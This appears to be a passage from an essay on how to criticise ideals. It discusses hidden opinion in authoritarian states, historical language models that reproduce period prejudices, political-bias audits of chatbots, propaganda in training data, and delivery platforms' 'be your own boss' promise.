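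The historian Stephen Kotkin gives the opposition much less credit. According to a critical essay in The New York Review of Books, he argues that except in Poland the communist establishment "brought down its own system", and he compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run. This is closer to Kuran's view than it sounds, because depositors in a bank run also act on what they expect others to do. But Kotkin is right that the rulers' conduct mattered. For decades East Europeans had expected Soviet tanks to put down any revolt, as they had in Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968. Once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear he would not send them, many people's thresholds must have fallen at the same time.

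A harder problem for Kuran is that nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, so almost any collapse can look like a confirmation. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations to examine what makes such cascades more or less likely, but a simulation cannot measure what the residents of a real apartment block think. Researchers need a way to ask them without putting them at risk.

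### Asking without exposing anyone

In a list experiment, researchers show half of the respondents three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and ask how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the country's leader. Suppose the first group agrees with 1.80 statements on average and the second with 2.47. The difference of 0.67 suggests that 67% support the leader. Researchers cannot tell whether a particular person in the second group does unless that person agrees with all four statements or none, so they pick harmless statements for which few people would agree with all three or none.

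The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran such experiments in China in June and November 2020. Each time they surveyed about 2,000 people online, with a sample that matched the census by age, sex, income and province. They also asked everyone the same questions directly.

| Statement | Agree when asked directly (June) | Agree according to the list experiments |
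|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% |

Fear even reversed the comparison between ethnic minorities and the Han majority. When the researchers asked directly, members of ethnic minorities, who had the most to fear from the government, expressed more support for Xi than the Han did. In the list experiments, support was about 20 points higher among the Han.

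In the list experiments, nearly 40% of respondents indicated that fear of repression kept them from protesting. Carter, Carter and Schick contrast this with 8% under direct questioning, but the 8% covers only people who had already said they would not protest, so the two percentages are not quite comparable.

Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, compares these results with those of earlier list experiments, most of which put trust in the national government or its leaders at between 62% and 77%. They include four that Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) ran in an online survey for *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, though their respondents were younger, richer and more urban than most Chinese people. Wenfang Tang's study found a gap of only about four points, but some of its harmless statements were about things other people could check, such as going to a match every week, which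 makes an answer less anonymous. Interviewers in face-to-face list experiments also report that respondents sometimes count on their fingers.

Carter, Carter and Schick are too confident in treating their figures as the most support the party could have. They reason that some respondents may have feared online surveillance even while answering a list. But Timothy Frye and colleagues, who had used the list method to study Vladimir Putin's popularity, later warned that it can understate support for reasons unrelated to fear. With about a thousand people in each group, the margin of error is also several points either way.

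Another approach is to count how often people decline to answer. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) compares non-response on questions about the regime with non-response on harmless political questions. In many authoritarian countries the difference was no larger than in democracies, which suggests people there may not find such questions very threatening. But a frightened person may think it safer to praise the government than to say "don't know".

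Judging by surveys in China, a majority probably supports the government, and a large minority hides its doubts. The surveys asked about a leader and a system of government. Someone who cares nothing for the socialist ideals in the constitution can still support both because the economy has grown.

### Claims and commands

An ideal that few people believe needs a different kind of criticism. Adorno's *Contribution to the Theory of Ideology* (1954) distinguishes ideology from propaganda that merely serves as an instrument of power. Ideology justifies an arrangement by claiming that it is fair or reasonable, and critics can compare that claim with what happens, as Marx did with the claim that worker and employer meet as equals. Adorno thought that National Socialist doctrine was not meant to survive such a comparison, and that even the people who spread it relied on threats and did not expect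 anyone to take it seriously as thought. He considered it naive to refute such a doctrine point by point, and recommended asking whom it served.

Whether an official slogan is a claim or an order depends on how people use it as well as on what it means. "The workers own the factories" is a claim, and Djilas could show that it was false. But when headquarters sends the greengrocer a sign and expects to see it in his window, it is giving him an order, and proving to him that the workers of the world are not united would not change what he is expected to do.

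However, Adorno underestimated how much people believed. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth showed in 2015 that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still markedly more antisemitic half a century later than Germans born before or after. Propaganda that begins as an order can become a sincere belief, especially in children. A critic therefore has to find out whether people believe a doctrine before deciding whether to argue with it.

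### Old words with a new meaning

In *Reconstructive Social Critique with a Genealogical Reservation*, Honneth (2001) argues that National Socialism also showed that an ideal can keep its name while its meaning in practice shifts, until it supports what it once opposed. Critics who appeal to an ideal must therefore first check how people now use it, a requirement Honneth calls a genealogical proviso. He uses genealogy to find out whether an ideal with a good source has since changed, whereas radical realists use it to ask whether a belief came from a suspect source.

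The Nazis kept the labour movement's language but changed its meaning. German unions had campaigned for decades to make 1 May a workers' holiday. Hitler's government granted the holiday in 1933 and celebrated the dignity of labour with huge parades. On 2 May, its stormtroopers occupied the union offices and arrested the unions' leaders. A law of January 1934 made each employer the "leader" of his plant and the workers his "retinue", who owed him loyalty, and set up courts of social honour. A metalworker who talked about the honour of labour in 1925 was probably asking for better pay and a say in the factory, but under the new law the same phrase meant being loyal to his employer, much as a vassal was to his lord.

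Immanent critics rely on people being ready to act on norms they already live by, an advantage Kauppinen also stresses. They lose this advantage once people no longer live by a norm. An appeal to workers' solidarity would not have moved Havel's greengrocer, because he had seen the phrase on so many lampposts that it no longer meant much to him.

Honneth's proviso raises the question of which meaning is the right one. Ideals also change for the better, as when the women at Seneca Falls rewrote the Declaration of Independence to include themselves. A record of the change is not enough to tell whether it was an improvement. Honneth thinks critics also need an account of why an ideal is justified, and for this he relies on the Frankfurt School's belief that reason develops over history. Someone who does not share that belief can still ask whom the words now constrain. "Workers of the world, unite!"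 was once a threat to employers. In 1980, Polish workers did unite in a trade union, Solidarity, which grew to about ten million members. The government, which professed to rule on the workers' behalf, declared martial law in December 1981 and interned the union's leaders.

### What the written record leaves out

A historian who read only the books and newspapers printed in Czechoslovakia in 1978 would conclude that almost everyone was devoted to socialism. But those texts show what people professed, and they may have believed something quite different. More of the same material would not help, because ten thousand signs from one headquarters are evidence of a single decision to print them. A language model trained on such texts has no more access than the historian to the opinion of the greengrocer who displays one of those signs.

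Other sources can correct the picture, including diaries, jokes, letters smuggled abroad, and essays such as Havel's, which readers copied on typewriters. These have their own bias, because people who write forbidden essays are unusual. Governments sometimes know more than they publish. *Now out of Never* cites an official Czechoslovak bulletin on public opinion that reminded pollsters it was not meant "even for your friends and acquaintances".

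Historians can still use official texts as evidence of what the authorities demanded. If a slogan vanishes from every newspaper in the same week, they can infer an order from above, but not that readers changed their minds.

### The sixth test

To find out whether people still profess the ideal when it is safe not to, a critic can look for evidence from settings where they risk nothing, such as secret ballots, anonymous surveys or conversations among friends. To find out whether the ideal still means what it used to, the critic can compare what it once required of powerful people with what it requires of them now, and look at what happens to those who invoke it against the powerful.

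Workers' solidarity in communist Poland shows why critics should ask both whether people still believe in an ideal and whether its official version has been distorted. In official use, solidarity had come to mean obedience to the party, but millions of Poles still believed in it enough to risk their jobs. A critic who noticed only the hollow slogans might have dismissed solidarity as a fraud, just when workers were about to use it against the government.

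People also hide what they think outside dictatorships. A sales assistant who must sign her company's statement of values each year has much the same reason for signing it as the greengrocer had for putting up his sign, although she risks far less and can look for another job. Her signature shows little about whether she shares the values.

The results are hard to interpret when people have only just become free to speak, because they may exaggerate their old opposition, or their opinions may really have changed in the excitement. East Germans' votes in March 1990 show what they wanted that month, but are weaker evidence of what they had thought in 1985.

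An ideal can be sincerely held and keep its original meaning, yet still be a bad one. A vassal who praises loyalty to his lord even among friends, and means by it exactly what his grandfather meant, may still be better off without a lord.

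## What language models absorb from ideological text

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text that include official slogans, sermons and editorials as well as protests against them. In training, the program repeatedly guesses the next word of a passage, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the right word more probable. If most books in the collection continue "a woman's place is" with "in the home", the program will too, whether or not that view is right. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training, in which people or other models rate its answers and the algorithm makes the preferred kind more probable.

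Pretraining and post-training both affect which opinions a model expresses. Suppose 70% of old texts on women's suffrage call women unfit to vote and 30% call them fit. A model that predicts these texts well will give the suffragists' view in about three answers out of ten, so a user who asks only once will probably not see it. Post-training could raise that share to nine in ten, or cut it to almost nothing, without adding any texts about women.

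### Models of 1913 and 1930

Historical language models learn only from text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented one of the largest in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), followed in June. It has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library.

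Ordinary post-training would fill such a model with modern attitudes, so talkie's makers took their first example questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude, a current model, to rate talkie's answers, and they admit that this made the model more modern. After this process, an earlier version answered in website-style lists. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule that every word in their example answers, apart from common words such as "the", had to appear in the old passage on which the answer was based.

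Some later facts still got into the models' training data. Talkie picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM gave an answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because libraries sometimes date a journal by its first issue, which let in volumes published decades later. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked in too, and these are harder to spot than a date. If a model with a 1913 cutoff produced objections to segregation, a researcher would have to rule out that its training data included text about the Civil Rights Act.

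### Race, sex and empire in the old texts

*The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) describes a user asking talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Talkie answered that it would not, that the races should stay apart, and that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. The paper also quotes another of its answers, which calls woman "inferior to a man intellectually".

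In *TimeCapsule* (2026), Hayk Grigorian and Hamed Yaghoobian examine the word "progress" in a model of nineteenth-century London English. Language models represent words as points in a mathematical space, where words used in similar ways lie close together. In this model, the neighbours of "progress" include "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while in a present-day model they are words like "improvement", "invention" and "machine". They conclude that Victorian writers equated progress with imperial rule, and they call the model's reproduction of this link "archival honesty". Their reading is plausible, but closeness does not show that writers approved of the link, because a pamphlet attacking the habit of calling conquest progress would also bring the two words together.

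*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes language models trained on Polish print from 1800 to 1918. Given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", two of the models continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model's column repeated an antisemitic stereotype of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper as a dangerous enemy who spread drunkenness and was unfit for public office. The larger model's column imitated a statistician's writing, with made-up figures. It put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at 700,000 and, three lines later, the number of all Jews there at 82,000.

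That heading invited antisemitism, so Kocur also tried 2,577 openings from texts that did not mention any national, ethnic or religious group. About 12% of the continuations (320) mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced, which suggests that a little over 1% of all the continuations were. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 0.4% to 3%.

Counts of prejudiced remarks depend on what the reader regards as prejudice, and they miss assumptions that nobody needed to state. A society column that lists a countess's guests but not her servants contains no hostile remarks. A model that learned from thousands of such columns will also leave out the servants, and a search for hostile remarks will not detect the omission.

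### An experiment with 240 people

People often believe their ancestors were kinder and more honest than people are now. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert call this the illusion of moral decline, because surveys over several decades show little change in how people rate the morality of their contemporaries. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether questioning talkie would weaken this belief. They registered the size of the study in advance and recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain.

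Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They were then randomly assigned to talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5, a current model. After a short conversation, they predicted how their model would complete four sentences drawn from a set of twelve. One sentence began with a married woman taking a paid job although her husband could support the household. Participants had up to three attempts per sentence to guess both the model's judgment and the reason it gave. Then they talked to the model again and repeated the ratings.

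| | Talkie (121 people) | GPT-5.5 (119 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People 100 years ago, before | 5.49 | 5.54 |
| People 100 years ago, after | 4.66 | 5.39 |
| Today's rating minus the rating for 100 years ago, before | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| Today's rating minus the rating for 100 years ago, after | 0.07 | −0.54 |

Participants who had questioned talkie no longer believed, on average, in moral decline. The gap they saw between past and present shrank by 0.79 points more than in the other group, with a margin of error from 0.44 to 1.15. It shrank because they came to think worse of people in the past, while their opinion of people today did not improve.

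The model talkie completed a sentence on marriage between people of different races with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage." Participants often asked it about women, race and homosexuality, and many pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups unequally. Frederick Douglass had made the same criticism of his country in 1852, but in this experiment it came from the participants rather than the model. Most participants said their own values had not changed, but many became more aware that moral judgements depend on time and place.

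The model talkie extends what some people wrote and others preserved, and Yakura and colleagues warn that it does not show what people in 1930 believed. Participants still seem to have treated its answers as evidence about the period, and the results would have been similar if those answers had been a caricature. The twelve sentences were also about disputed issues such as abortion and the death penalty, and the two models took opposite sides on ten of them. Someone who hears a harsh view of interracial marriage may conclude that people in 1930 cared less about kindness, although the same people may have been very kind to their neighbours.

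GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, style and ability as well as in training text, and participants knew which kind of model they were talking to. Levine and colleagues have built a better comparison, a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of training as talkie but with text from today's web. Yakura and colleagues suggest using it next. They measured the change only minutes after the conversation, so it may not last.

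### Who is missing from the archive

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that these models describe surviving archives, not past minds. It separates claims about texts, public discourse and whole populations. For example, talkie could help show that many newspapers of 1930 called women unfit for high office. It would take more evidence to show that politicians usually discussed women that way, and much more to show that most people agreed.

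Polay and colleagues object that the published record favours white, male and elite writers. Much of what other people said was never printed, and much of what was printed has not been digitised. Talkie's makers have not released their training text, so outsiders cannot check whose writing it includes. Their website now flags offensive answers, but users can still read them by clicking "Show it anyway". Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer gives a narrow and incomplete view of the past.

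They go further and say that largely the white elite thought women intellectually inferior, but the gaps in the archive don't show that. In 1936 the polling firm Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her, and about four-fifths did not. The question wasn't about women's intellect, and Gallup's early samples had too few women and Black Southerners. Still, the result suggests that the people missing from the archive may have shared the prejudices of those in it.

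Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available polls on eight questions and found the same majority view on five. Coin tosses would match at least five about a third of the time. The polls were also taken after talkie's texts were written, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. Even a complete archive would not show which writers meant what they wrote, because people falsify their preferences in print as well as in speech.

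Göttlich, Loibner and Voth are more hopeful in *History LLMs*. They have built a family of models called Ranke-4B and expect such models to extend measurements of attitudes to times before opinion polls. They also report a warning from a researcher named Ahmad that a model may reproduce colonial hierarchies, because those hierarchies influenced which documents survived and which languages dominate the collections.

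People in the past also disagreed with one another. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930 to test whether models can represent a particular point of view. One question is about how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist who wrote a history of the subject in 1922, would have. Basu stressed that Indians had founded a college long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum, whereas a commission appointed by the colonial government had given Macaulay the credit.

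On questions like this, talkie gave the highest probability to a correct answer 25% of the time, compared with 14% for its modern twin. Old texts therefore helped it distinguish viewpoints, though it was still usually wrong. When models wrote their own answers, commercial ones did better than historical ones, but none was fully convincing. A user who asks what "the Victorians" thought is likely to get a stereotype.

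### Could such a model criticise its own period?

The texts that taught these models prejudice also include abolitionist speeches and suffragist pamphlets, so a model could repeat criticism of its period if a user asked for it. It would be more interesting if a model could work out a criticism that its texts did not supply, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. The nearest project is *ProgressGym* (2024), a collection of 18 models trained on texts from 1221 to 2022. *ProgressGym* aims to find ways for AI systems to follow changes in human values over time, so that today's values do not become fixed. It did not set out to test whether a model of one century could find fault with that century.

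Slavery would be a good subject for such a test. Researchers could train one model on American texts from before the Civil War, and a second on the same texts without abolitionist writing and the replies to it. Researchers would then give both models the Declaration of Independence and Virginia's slave laws, and have them complete a sentence about whether the laws are compatible with the Declaration and why. The second model would not have seen the speeches of Douglass, who drew on the same materials.

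| Model with all the texts | Model without the abolitionists | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the conflict | Finds the conflict | The model can derive the criticism from the professed ideal |
| Finds the conflict | Does not find it | The first model is repeating the abolitionists |
| Does not find it | Does not find it | The models are too weak, or the defence of slavery drowned out the criticism |

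A model might report a conflict between any two documents, so the researchers should include laws that are consistent with the Declaration. A model might also be unable to compare a rule with a practice, which they could check by asking about a library that promises to lend books to every member but turns away members with red hair. If a model identifies the problem with the library but not with slavery, the failure probably has more to do with its training texts than its ability. This check is important for TypewriterLM, because its best version correctly dated and described only about 6% of the pre-1913 events that Luo and colleagues asked about.

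The researchers should sample many answers and report how often each occurs, because reporting only the most common one would hide minority views. They should separately count answers that say the Declaration was never meant for Black people. Chief Justice Taney used that claim in the Dred Scott case to remove the conflict between the Declaration and slavery, and a model could adopt it without contradicting itself. Historians could sort the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

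The hardest part would be removing the critics' arguments, because defenders of slavery quoted abolitionists in order to attack them, and sermons on other subjects borrowed from them. If traces of abolitionism remained, the second model's success would be hard to interpret. Success without those traces would be good evidence for immanent critique, since it would mean that the society's own ideal and laws were enough to produce the objection.

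### Models from different countries

Current models are trained on writing by abolitionists, slaveholders and later historians, and their makers have also trained them to be acceptable to customers and governments. Researchers audit these models by asking many of them the same questions and comparing the answers.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, by Maarten Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University, is one of the largest audits, first released in 2024 and since published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The published version covers 19 models from the United States, Europe, China, Russia and the Arab world. Political questionnaires often make a model refuse or choose an answer it would not otherwise give, so the team instead asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in its own words, in each of the six official languages of the United Nations. In a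 separate step, the model rated how favourably each description presented the person. The researchers also labelled the figures by the causes associated with them, such as human rights or a strong state, to see which causes each model favoured.

Western models tended to give more favourable answers about figures associated with liberal democracy than other models did. The American models also differed from one another, and Google's Gemini was especially favourable to people associated with progressive causes such as equality and multiculturalism. Chinese models differed according to whether they were aimed at international users or the domestic market. The language of the question also affected the answers. The first version of the study compared English with Chinese, and found that answers about critics of Beijing, such as the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, were more favourable in English.

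The study's title claims more than its method can establish. A model may resemble its makers because they chose its opinions, or because they and the model learned from the same newspapers. The makers' convictions are unlikely to explain why one model gives different answers in two languages, since the same people made it. The ratings also cannot show whether praise was fair, and a doctor who ended an epidemic deserves a more favourable description than a general who started a war. Companies have since replaced most of the models in the study, so its particular rankings are out of date.

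Buyl and colleagues doubt that any neutral standpoint exists from which to correct these differences, and they worry about governments that demand one. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Both rules give officials some power to decide which answers are acceptable.

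### State media in the training text

Governments can also influence models without regulating them, by filling the web with their own material. In an early demonstration in 2021, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained simple language programs on two online encyclopedias, Chinese Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, which operates under Chinese censorship. The program trained on Wikipedia placed "democracy" closer to words such as "stability", while the one trained on Baidu Baike placed it closer to "chaos".

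In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Waight, Yang, Roberts and colleagues found large amounts of text from China's state-coordinated media in open datasets that developers use to train language models. Commercial models could complete distinctive propaganda phrases, which suggests that they had learned from this material. They also described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

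Chinese speakers might write more warmly about their country even without state influence. To separate this explanation from the effect of propaganda, the researchers took a model with public parameters and trained it further on state media. The model then gave more favourable answers about China's government. This experiment is the strongest part of the study because the researchers changed the training text themselves and saw the answers change. It does not show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from propaganda, since their makers keep most of the training text secret.

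State media are easy to collect as training text because they are free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block the programs that collect it. Editors under orders also print the same article in many places. A historian who finds one article in 300 newspapers will suspect a single author and discount the repetition, but training a language model on all 300 copies may have the same effect as training it on 300 independent examples of which words follow which. Developers delete exact copies for this reason, though lightly reworded ones are harder to catch.

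### Text or post-training?

Researchers disagree about whether the political leanings of current models come mainly from training text or from post-training. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) emphasises the training text. It describes GPT-3 (2020) as having an "American accent", meaning a preference for individual rights, autonomy and markets, and attributes this to training text that was mostly English and mostly from the United States. When given passages that expressed other values, GPT-3 tended to shift their moral emphasis towards American ones.

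In 2023 Shangbin Feng and colleagues tested the influence of text directly by further training existing models on left-wing or right-wing news and online discussions. The models' answers to political questions moved in the corresponding direction, though usually not very far. In 2025 Tanise Ceron and colleagues examined OLMo 2, a model whose makers have published all its training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, and the data for the first stage of training contained much more political text than the data for post-training. The majority view in the documents also matched the model's positions on particular policies, but this match doesn't show which stage influenced those positions most.

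For evidence of post-training's effects, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models before and after it in 2023, using questions from American opinion polls. Plain text predictors gave answers closest to those of people with moderate politics and lower incomes. Post-trained models gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. One put the probability of approving of President Joe Biden at more than 99%, although no large group of Americans was so united. David Rozado reported in 2024 that 24 chatbots mostly scored left of centre on political tests, while plain predictors scored near the middle. But he cautioned that the predictors often gave incoherent answers, and random answers also average near the middle.

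The two influences are easier to tell apart in a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, which avoided many questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version post-trained on about 40,000 prompts about censored subjects, and this version answered such questions. Some of what it said may have come from the new examples, but so little training could hardly have taught it modern Chinese history. R1 probably had most of the knowledge already, and DeepSeek's post-training had kept the model from including it in its answers.

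Instructions that a company adds to each conversation can have a similar effect. In July 2025, xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. The company had not retrained Grok in between, so the material behind these posts must already have been available to the model.

Training text seems to determine which views a model can express, and post-training strongly influences which of them it usually expresses. Their relative influence will vary between models. Researchers could measure it by giving the same post-training to two models trained on different texts, and different post-training to two copies of one model. Talkie and its modern twin would suit the first comparison.

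Post-training may also make a model worse at questioning the norms of its own time. *token and taboo*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies train models to be harmless by current standards. In America in 1850, it was taboo to say there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships. A company that post-trained a model to satisfy most white customers at the time would have taught it to avoid saying this, even if its training texts contained arguments for that view. The essay rates current models as fairly good at discussing ethics and describes a prompt for testing whether they can identify taboos worth questioning.

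### Differences of outlook

The audits measure ideology in the neutral sense of political outlook. If one model's output praises a minister for defending free markets and another's criticises the same minister for neglecting the poor, an audit can record the difference. It cannot show which output is right or whether either helps to keep someone in power. To show that the praise helps to keep someone in power, a critic would have to examine what the minister did, who could have stopped it, and whether such praise makes people more willing to tolerate it.

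Knowing where a model's answer came from is closer to what a critic needs. If state media taught a model to praise the state, those in power helped produce a belief that justifies their power, which is the fault Aytac and Rossi look for. But the praise may be deserved, and the critic still has to find out whether anyone believes it. A reader in Shanghai who has heard the same phrases since childhood may notice them no more than the greengrocer's customers noticed his sign.

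Audits that compare models with one another can detect only disagreements, so they miss assumptions that all the models share. If every model described high earners as people who had earned their success, comparing their answers would show no difference. An audit of chatbots in a feudal society might likewise find disagreement about which lord deserved the most loyalty, but miss the shared assumption that people needed lords.

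## Could an AI tell a sound ideal from a distorted one?

Someone who wants an AI's help in judging an ideal needs more than a comparison between models. A critic can use the six tests from the earlier cases to examine the ideal itself. Most of these tests depend on facts about how people live, and a model trained on text has only some of those facts.

| Test | What the critic needs | What a text-trained model has | Standard the test assumes |
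|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defeat: does following the ideal regularly cause breaches of it? | Records over several years and an explanation of the cause | Many explanations, fewer records | Consistency, and a reason to reform the practice instead of dropping the ideal |
| Acceptance: does belief in the ideal make people accept an arrangement whatever the facts? | Experiments that vary the facts | Published experiments, if there are any | Beliefs should respond to evidence |
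| Exclusion: can the people left out restate the ideal in their own favour? | Their own words, and the likely effects of the change | Plenty of text, but little by them | Domination is bad |
| Means: can the people praised enjoy what the praise promises, and do they endorse it after comparing experiences? | Laws, incomes and private testimony | Laws and some statistics | People should be able to direct their own lives |
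| Source: does the power that the belief justifies also sustain the belief? | Who spreads it, and what happens to those who deny it | Published histories, few internal documents | Nobody should judge their own case |
| Sincerity: do people profess the ideal when they are safe, and does it still mean what it did? | Anonymous surveys, secret ballots and older texts | Good evidence of changes in wording, poor evidence of private opinion | Private conviction counts for more than public profession |

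It makes sense to begin by checking whether people sincerely hold the ideal, because analysing a slogan is of little use if they repeat it only out of fear. The critic should then settle what the ideal promises and to whom, since most of the other tests compare that promise with what happens. The source test is best left until late, because a critic who starts by asking who profits from a belief will easily find somebody and may then read everything else as confirmation.

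Current AI assistants can fill many of the gaps in their training text by searching the web and analysing data, but not if nobody recorded the missing information. An AI could interview people, but a man working without a residence permit, for example, has good reason not to confide in software that keeps a log.

### "Be your own boss"

Companies such as Uber Eats and Deliveroo have told delivery riders that they will be their own boss. In many countries the riders are self-employed contractors who receive orders through an app and supply their own bicycle or scooter. The promise is a good test of the procedure because it is recent, many riders like it, and there is evidence on both sides.

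Delivery riders seem to value their independence sincerely. Vernet, Dablanc and colleagues surveyed 503 riders in Paris and 502 in Lyon face to face in October 2025 for a French university project (*Étude sur les livreurs des plateformes de livraison instantanée*, 2026). Riders widely liked being their own boss and working when they wanted, and most said they were satisfied with their income.

But the phrase means less than it used to. A self-employed plumber sets her own prices, builds up a list of customers and can take on an assistant. A meal delivery rider usually accepts a fee set by the company and may never see the same customer again. The main freedom he still has is choosing his hours.

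The promise leaves out riders who cannot open an account because they have no right to work. Many rent one instead, including 75% of the Paris riders and 21% of the Lyon riders in Vernet and colleagues' survey. Médecins du Monde's *Rapport de l’enquête SANTE-COURSE* (2026) covers 1,004 riders in Paris and Bordeaux, nearly three-quarters of whom rented. They paid the account's owner an average of €528 a month, while the average income in the whole sample was €1,480 before expenses. About three in ten renters reported economic or administrative abuse by the owner, who was in effect a boss with especially little accountability.

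These riders can use the promise to argue that if they are running a business, they should have an account in their own name and a say over prices. Some riders have set up cooperatives, which come closer to the original ideal than the apps do, but Vernet and colleagues note that very few people work in them.

Most riders also lack the means to act as their own boss. Those in the Médecins du Monde survey earned €5.83 an hour before expenses, about half the French minimum wage, and usually worked 63 hours a week. A written question to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, gives a higher figure for Uber Eats riders, about €10.10 before social contributions. The two sources may count waiting time differently. Médecins du Monde also recruited riders at waiting spots and through associations that help them, where badly paid riders are probably easier to find. Even the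 higher figure is low for riders who pay for their own repairs and earn nothing when they are ill.

A business owner who dislikes a customer's terms can look elsewhere, but about 70% of the riders in both Paris and Lyon said they could find no other work. Only 2% belong to a union, so few have an organised way to compare experiences. In Médecins du Monde's survey, 91% of riders without a residence permit said they would not want to go on delivering full-time if they obtained one. This hints at what some riders would choose if they had better options, but the question was hypothetical, and the answers are weak evidence about French citizens who deliver part-time.

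The promise of flexible hours may also be self-defeating. If anyone with an account can log on at any time, more riders share the same orders, so each waits longer and has to work more hours to earn the same amount. The figures in the parliamentary question fit this account. Between 2021 and 2024, gross hourly income fell by 25.9% at Uber Eats and 12.9% at Deliveroo, while unpaid waiting time rose by 35.3% and 16.9%. After the fall at Uber Eats, a rider who used to earn enough in 40 hours needs 54, and so has less freedom over his week. But the companies may instead have cut the fees they pay riders, or customers may have ordered less after the pandemic. A critic would need data from cities that limited the number of riders to tell these explanations apart.

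The source test gives a mixed result. The belief that riders are independent saves the companies sick pay and social insurance, and the companies have worked hard to spread it. In 2020 Uber, DoorDash and others spent about $200 million on a successful ballot campaign in California to keep their drivers self-employed. Workers could also be penalised for acting on their supposed independence. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed work, who lost access to later shifts even if they had been ill or on strike. Yet the belief does not rest on advertising alone, because riders can see that nobody stops them from logging off at three in the afternoon.

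There is no good evidence yet on whether the promise of being their own boss makes riders accept bad terms. Many are satisfied with an income below the minimum wage, but they may be comparing it with no income. To find out, researchers could show randomly chosen riders accurate figures on pay and on how the app allocates orders. If those who prize being their own boss rated a controlling company as highly as a hands-off one, the ideal would be hiding the company's control from them.

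### A verdict on the promise

Counting passes and failures would be a poor way to judge the promise, because the tests apply to different parts of it. The evidence of sincerity concerns hours, which many riders do control, but the evidence about means mostly concerns prices and access to work, which they don't. The slogan covers both, so a company can respond to complaints about prices or access to work by pointing to riders' control over their hours.

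Courts have disagreed about such work too. Spain's Supreme Court held in 2020 that a Glovo rider was an employee, partly because the essential equipment was the company's app, not the rider's phone and motorcycle. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that Deliveroo riders were not in an employment relationship that would give their union a right to bargain for them under European human rights law. The riders could send a substitute, turn down orders and work for competitors. These rulings are evidence about control, but neither court had to decide whether the ideal was distorted. Employment status doesn't settle how much freedom workers have, since an employee may have more than a contractor.

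The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives more weight to the facts of the work than to the label in the contract. If the facts indicate direction and control, the law presumes that the rider is an employee, and the company has to prove otherwise. According to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of the platform work directive* (2025), every draft had included a single presumption for the whole EU. The final text instead refers to each country's own concept of employment. The standard is therefore largely internal to each country, so the same deliveries could make someone an employee in one country and a contractor in another.

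Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, and unions warn that some of the others plan to weaken the protections they already have. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) identifies the four in its keywords as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania.

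It would be fair to keep the ideal and reject much of the advertising. Wanting to work without a supervisor is reasonable, and riders who say they enjoy choosing their hours should be believed. The claim that a rider runs his own business is mostly false where the company sets his fee and decides which orders he sees, but it may be close to true for the student who has her own account, delivers six hours a week and could stop tomorrow.

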